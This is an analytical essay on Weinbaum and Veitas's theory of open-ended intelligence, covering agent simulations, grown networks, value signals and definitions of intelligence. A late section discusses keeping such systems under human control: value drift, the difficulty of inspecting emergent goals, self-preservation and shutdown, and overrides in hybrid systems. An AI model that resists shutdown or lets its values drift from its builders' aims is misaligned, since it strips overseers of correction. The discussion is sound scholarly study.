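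In each simulated network, Veitas planted a chain of items that would form a cycle if the software linked them correctly, and compared two ways of finding that cycle. The central search collected every item and compared it with every other. In the local search, each agent looked only among its acquaintances, their acquaintances and so on, up to a set number of steps. Veitas ran 1,554 simulations, which took 757 hours of simulation time and recorded about a billion events.

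The central search was almost always faster. The local search was slightly faster when the network contained few similarity links, but it soon became slower as their number grew. This is partly because local searches run independently, so several may find the same cycle, and there is no easy way to stop the rest once one has succeeded.

The shape of the network also affected the local search. When Veitas connected the agents at random, searches of 5 or 10 steps often missed the cycle, and even 30 steps didn't guarantee success. He also used small-world networks, in which short paths connect even distant agents. No two agents in these networks were more than 10 steps apart, so a 10-step search always found the cycle, while a 5-step search sometimes didn't.

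Veitas argues that the comparison favours the central search because the goal was known in advance, and that self-organisation is worth the extra effort when the problem is unclear. This is plausible, but it means the experiment offers no evidence for the advantage that matters most to the theory. Veitas adds that a fair test would need tasks involving uncertainty, and doubts whether anyone can design such tasks within the usual method of testing hypotheses.

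Veitas measured how long the searches took and whether they succeeded, but didn't test for super-agents or general ability. The agents in a cycle make one exchange and then the cycle dissolves. The results don't indicate that the agents go on to act as a unit. The simulation also includes only part of the growth process. Similarity links make later searches possible, so activity and structure affect each other, but the similarity search only adds links and never weakens them. Veitas's motivating example is a flea market, where buyers often discover what they want by looking around and haggling. The simulation leaves out this discovery, since it represents each item by a number and has no haggling.

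Testing for a super-agent would have been difficult but perhaps not impossible. *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (2025) describes detecting new, higher-level individuals as a major unsolved problem, because most methods require researchers to decide beforehand what counts as an individual. The cluster index doesn't require this. With a billion recorded events, Veitas could at least have tried it on small groups of agents.

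Weinbaum and Veitas have also applied their ideas outside simulation. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) treats the web as a system of people, computers and digital artifacts that could get better at making sense of things. *Living Cognitive Society* describes society as an ecology of overlapping subsystems and leaves to future research the question of how to govern it without a fixed hierarchy.

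### Neural networks grown from local rules

In *Structure as Computation*, Zhou (2026) grew a neural network by simulating the development of brain tissue from a single stem cell, using rules inferred from mouse gene activity. The cells divided, moved and matured, and mature neurons formed connections with compatible neighbours. Of 5,000 cells, 85 became neurons. Zhou then kept the connections between these neurons fixed and trained only the input and output connections, using the usual gradient method. After one pass through the training data, the network correctly classified about 92% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 40.5% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, both standard tests.

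These figures are weak evidence that growth helps. Without the grown connections, Zhou's formula reduces to an ordinary network with one layer of 85 units, and such networks also typically exceed 90% on MNIST after one training pass. Zhou writes that a random network of the same density didn't learn as quickly, but gives no accuracy for it after training. The reported 200,400 connections are also about 28 times the maximum for 85 neurons with one connection in each direction per pair. Weinbaum and Veitas's process requires a network's activity to reshape its structure, which never happens here because the wiring stays fixed once training starts.

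*Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity* (2025) comes closer on this point. Local rules keep rewiring the controller while it operates, although gradient training still sets the connection strengths.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) tested the Hebbian rule on a larger scale, using 50,000 networks. They were grown with *MorphoNAS* (2025), a method in which simulated chemical signals guide growth from a single cell. In one example, 200 steps of growth on a 10-by-10 grid produced 10 neurons and 36 connections. The learning rule's settings mattered less on their own than how the rule interacted with the network's structure. This suggests that choosing a good link rule won't be enough to grow an agent, because the same rule may work well in one starting population and badly in another.

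## Goals, values and open-ended intelligence

A process that strengthens links between compatible agents can preserve a harmful habit as easily as a useful one. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore add value systems, which are signals that speed up or slow down changes in the links. They model these signals on emotions, which they suggest steer a person's development by making the person more or less sensitive to their surroundings.

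They write that values don't select links directly, so it isn't obvious how a mere change of speed could steer anything. Added to the earlier link rule, a value signal $v$ would multiply the whole change:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + v_t\,(\eta\,x_i x_j - \delta\,w_t)$$

If $v$ is constant, it changes how quickly the link settles but not the strength it settles at. A value can select links by determining when the agents learn, but only if it varies with what they are doing. Suppose $v$ is 1 when the system is doing well, which is half the time, and 0 otherwise. Agents A and B are active together in 50% of the good moments and 10% of the bad ones, while C and D are active together in 10% of the good moments and 50% of the bad ones. Without the signal, both pairs coincide 30% of the time, and with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ both links settle at around 0.6. With the signal, the agents learn only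 in the good moments, so the link between A and B settles at around 1 and the link between C and D at around 0.2.

Values also carry influence between scales, because agents at any scale receive value signals from the scales below and above. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) give the example of social pressures that raise a person's stress, which affects organs and then cells. Influence also runs upward if a cell turns cancerous, because the illness changes what the person can do in society. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that signals from below constrain less at each higher scale, even though they can look like fixed instincts. Hunger, for example, limits what a person can do but doesn't determine what a firm will make.

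### Where values come from

Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) argue in *Value-dependent selection in the brain* that evolution supplies the first values. Certain brain systems respond from the start to things that matter for survival, such as food. They send signals widely through the brain and release substances that affect how connections between neurons change, which makes helpful behaviour more likely to recur.

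Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, start instead from how a living system keeps itself going. Whatever helps or hinders the processes that maintain a cell is good or bad for the cell, without a separate part of the cell having to judge it so. They also argue that a system whose identity comes entirely from a designer can only follow the design, however lifelike its behaviour.

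Weinbaum and Veitas think the difference between the two accounts may be superficial. They accept some "innate" values as starting constraints and hold that values then develop along with the system. They rely on a simulation by Friston and colleagues as evidence that new values can come from old ones.

The simulated brain learned to turn its gaze towards a visual stimulus, with value signals controlling how its connections changed. Friston and colleagues then let the connections leading into the value system change too, and performance improved. Wu, in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, says the comparison was between the intact model and one in which the visual input to the simulated amygdala had been cut. Both models learned, but the intact one learned faster.

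Friston and colleagues also tried second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains value from another cue that already has it. For example, a dog that has learned to associate a light with food can learn to respond to a tone that comes before the light, even if food never directly follows the tone. The model learned to discriminate between sounds without direct positive reinforcement, and even with slight negative reinforcement. Value responses also transferred from one sense to another.

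This is good evidence that a neutral cue can acquire value, at least in a simulated brain. But the tone matters only because of its connection with something that already mattered. The result with negative reinforcement suggests that acquired values can outweigh weak innate ones, which is a step towards independence. These findings still fall well short of what Weinbaum and Veitas hypothesise, which is that systems in general can repeatedly acquire whole new sets of values from established ones. They leave the mechanism to future research.

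A value signal can also lose its meaning when behaviour changes. In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo used artificial evolution to design a simulated robot that drove towards a light and produced a signal estimating how close it was. The signal followed the distance well, though its rule looks absurd, since it was highest when only the left light sensor was active and near zero when only the right one was. The rule worked because the robot approached from the right and then circled the light anticlockwise, which kept the light on its left.

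Rohde and Di Paolo then fixed this rule and evolved the connections between sensors and wheels to maximise the signal. The light-seeking soon deteriorated, and they show one robot avoiding the light after 50 generations. They call this "semantic drift". The robot is deliberately minimal, and a signal based on the true distance presumably wouldn't have drifted this way. Still, a value that is reliable for one way of behaving can become unreliable once it starts to change that behaviour. This is a serious problem for Weinbaum and Veitas, whose systems are supposed to keep changing.

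### Intelligence before goals

In the 2015 paper, which also appeared later in journal and conference versions, Weinbaum and Veitas turn to the definition of intelligence itself. They criticise the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also express this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

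Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. $V$ is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and one that takes 10 more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight.

Weinbaum and Veitas object that this takes the agent, its capacities, the environment and the goal as given, and so leaves out any intelligence involved in forming them. The objection seems right, since the formula can't be calculated without a finished agent and a finished list of environments.

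Some of Weinbaum and Veitas's other arguments are weaker. They write that a universal goal would be absurd, because whatever served one part of it would harm another. But Legg and Hutter score an agent separately in each environment, each with its own rewards, and add up the scores, so the agent isn't given every goal at once.

Weinbaum and Veitas also argue that the agent can discover how the environment behaves but can't change that behaviour, which would exclude environments where other agents form their goals during the interaction. Yet an environment in the formula can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so it could contain a program that forms its goals as it runs. Only the underlying rules stay fixed. Weinbaum and Veitas's objection to ordinary self-organisation, that someone has laid out all the possibilities in advance, still applies.

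Weinbaum and Veitas's alternative, open-ended intelligence, is the process in which a population of agents reaches higher levels of coordination and forms new agents and goals along the way. This process still solves problems, but they have no definite form at the start, and an observer can work them out only from the solutions. A wing looks like a solution to the problem of flight, though no animal was trying to fly before wings began to form. Their leading example is evolution, which they think deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. They call their conception complementary to Legg and Hutter's, so they accept that skill at reaching goals is also a kind of intelligence.

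### Identity without self-preservation

Di Paolo and colleagues deny that specific values are given in advance, but they keep one basic value, the conservation of the system's identity. Weinbaum and Veitas reject even this. In their view, sense-making begins before there is any identity to conserve, and it can break up an existing identity as well as maintain one.

The fluid identity of the dynamic core fits this view. Di Paolo and colleagues call a system operationally closed when each of its processes depends on others in the same system. Weinbaum and Veitas require only that some closed network exists most of the time, and it can be a different one at different times. If a system lost a random 10% of its members at each change and none returned, fewer than a tenth of the original members would remain after 22 changes. Weinbaum and Veitas regard an entity with a permanent identity as a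 special case, one that has nearly stopped changing or changes very slowly compared with its surroundings.

Weinbaum and Veitas use a market to explain how values arise. Traders in different places first agree on different prices for the same good, and the prices converge as news spreads. Before a value settles, they call it a proto-value, and it may conflict with others. Once settled, it can help define a stable individual, much as a steady body temperature helps define a mammal.

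The market is a good example of a new value forming at a higher scale, but it doesn't show values arising where there were none, because the traders already want to buy low and sell high. The growth process has a similar gap, since its link rules favour compatible interactions, and whoever writes those rules has arguably given the population its first value. Weinbaum and Veitas reply that the tendency to form habits is a product of individuation, but they also write of an "ontological bias" towards order, which seems to be given from the start.

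Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the SingularityNET project, admires Weinbaum's idea of open-ended intelligence but changes it considerably. In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, he responds to Weinbaum's doctoral thesis on the subject. He defines open-ended intelligence, in what he says are his own words, as the ability to maintain a system as an individual while enabling it to become something beyond its current reality, under uncertainty and with limited resources. He turns this definition into two goals for an AI system: to maintain and transcend itself, and to help all systems do the same. Because staying the same conflicts with changing radically, he proposes to express these goals in paraconsistent logic, which tolerates contradictions.

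Weinbaum and Veitas treat open-ended intelligence as a process that can come before any agent, whereas Goertzel treats it as an ability that a system has. Goertzel also uses "individuation" mainly to mean an individual's survival, while Weinbaum and Veitas follow Simondon and use it to mean an individual's formation. As a result, Goertzel brings back the self-preservation that they had removed, and he gives the system permanent top-level goals. His version is easier to build into software but loses much of what was distinctive about theirs.

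### What the idea excludes

Weinbaum and Veitas write that galaxies, rivers, buildings and wars have some intelligence, though usually a limited kind. They describe a collection of wholly unrelated agents as stupid, but it is hard to see what else they would call entirely unintelligent.

Weinbaum and Veitas could answer that only open-ended intelligence matters to them, meaning systems still in the process of becoming intelligent. This rules out a finished machine that can no longer change, but it doesn't clearly rule out a river, whose flow cuts its channel while the channel directs the flow, as transduction requires. Intelligence might come in degrees, as temperature does, and they say they see no merit in drawing a sharp line around cognition. But then they need a scale on which a river scores low and a child scores high, and their formula for measuring intelligence is unfinished.

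The theory also has no obvious place for failure. If every individual solves a problem, and one can infer the problem only from the individual, then whatever forms has solved its problem. Weinbaum and Veitas say that a cancerous cell can be as stable as a healthy one. One can call the cancerous cell a mistake only by the values of the patient, who exists at a higher scale. Finding a lot of open-ended intelligence in a system therefore doesn't show whether its results are good for anyone.

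### Keeping such a system to human purposes

If goals emerge during development, a builder can't fix them beforehand. Weinbaum and Veitas concede that open-ended intelligence seems "inherently unpredictable as to its final products" and is therefore difficult to put to use. They suggest research into whether people can guide self-organisation and into combining open-ended systems with goal-directed ones, but they provide no design. Their model allows some inferences about control that they don't make themselves.

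If values constrain less at each higher scale, giving the starting agents values that favour human interests would do least to constrain the largest agents, which are probably the most powerful. Rohde and Di Paolo's robot suggests that a fixed signal may also stop measuring what the builder cared about, even if the system keeps scoring well on it.

It is also hard to choose when to inspect a system's goals. Early in development, there are only proto-values, so an inspector would have no definite goals to examine. Later the goals are definite but resist change, since Weinbaum and Veitas define settled values as ones that the system regulates. There may be a useful period in between, but no one has shown how to recognise it. Because the system's identity is fluid, a safety test would apply only to the version tested, and the builder would have to keep repeating it.

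People might have better control from a higher scale, by choosing which agents take part in larger projects, much as an employer influences which skills people learn. This depends on people staying at that scale. In a footnote to the 2014 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas write that values from a higher scale may destabilise individuals whose existence no longer matters there. If people were among the agents that make up a super-agent, the model does not guarantee that the super-agent's values would protect them.

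A system that doesn't put its own continuation first might be easier to switch off. The theory doesn't guarantee such a system, because it allows values that serve self-preservation as well as values that don't.

Goertzel is more optimistic about the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. He argues that an open-ended intelligence wouldn't pursue such a goal, because reaching it would destroy the system's own individuality. He allows that a paperclip maximiser might be possible, but would class it with atom bombs as a rogue physical process and not as a general intelligence, though that wouldn't make it any less dangerous. Goertzel also thinks it is generally impossible or infeasible to foresee which goals an open-ended system will pursue after it transforms itself, so it might still pursue many other goals that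 people don't want.

If the goal-directed part of a hybrid system can always override the open-ended part, people keep some control but limit what can develop. A builder might happily accept that limit, but the system would no longer be fully open-ended in Weinbaum and Veitas's sense. Without such an override, the original goal becomes one influence among several.

### AI trained towards set objectives

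In 2015 Weinbaum and Veitas contrasted truly general intelligence with "goal oriented and therefore limited types of intelligence". AI systems of late 2026 make it hard to defend the inference that intelligence is limited because it is goal oriented. Developers train these systems towards set objectives, such as predicting text or completing tasks that a grader can check, yet the systems have broad abilities.

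The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem, a mathematical problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

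Giving a system an objective evidently doesn't confine it to a narrow set of skills, probably because some objectives are so broad that meeting them takes many different abilities. Users can then give the trained system a new goal each time. Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that the training material comes from people, who went through a long development, so the machines inherit the products of a process they didn't go through. Even if that is true, a builder can get broad competence without recreating the process.

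These results don't test whether goals and agents can form unaided, because people supplied the goals. Clients wrote the freelance briefs, and mathematicians posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before OpenAI set its agents to work on it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen, but that dispute doesn't affect where the goal came from.

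Ten thousand agents working together look like one of Weinbaum and Veitas's populations, and some may have formed super-agents. The proof alone doesn't show whether they did, since an organiser can divide a job among thousands of workers who never become a unit. To find out, researchers would need records of what the agents sent one another and a way to tell whether any groups formed that OpenAI hadn't set up.
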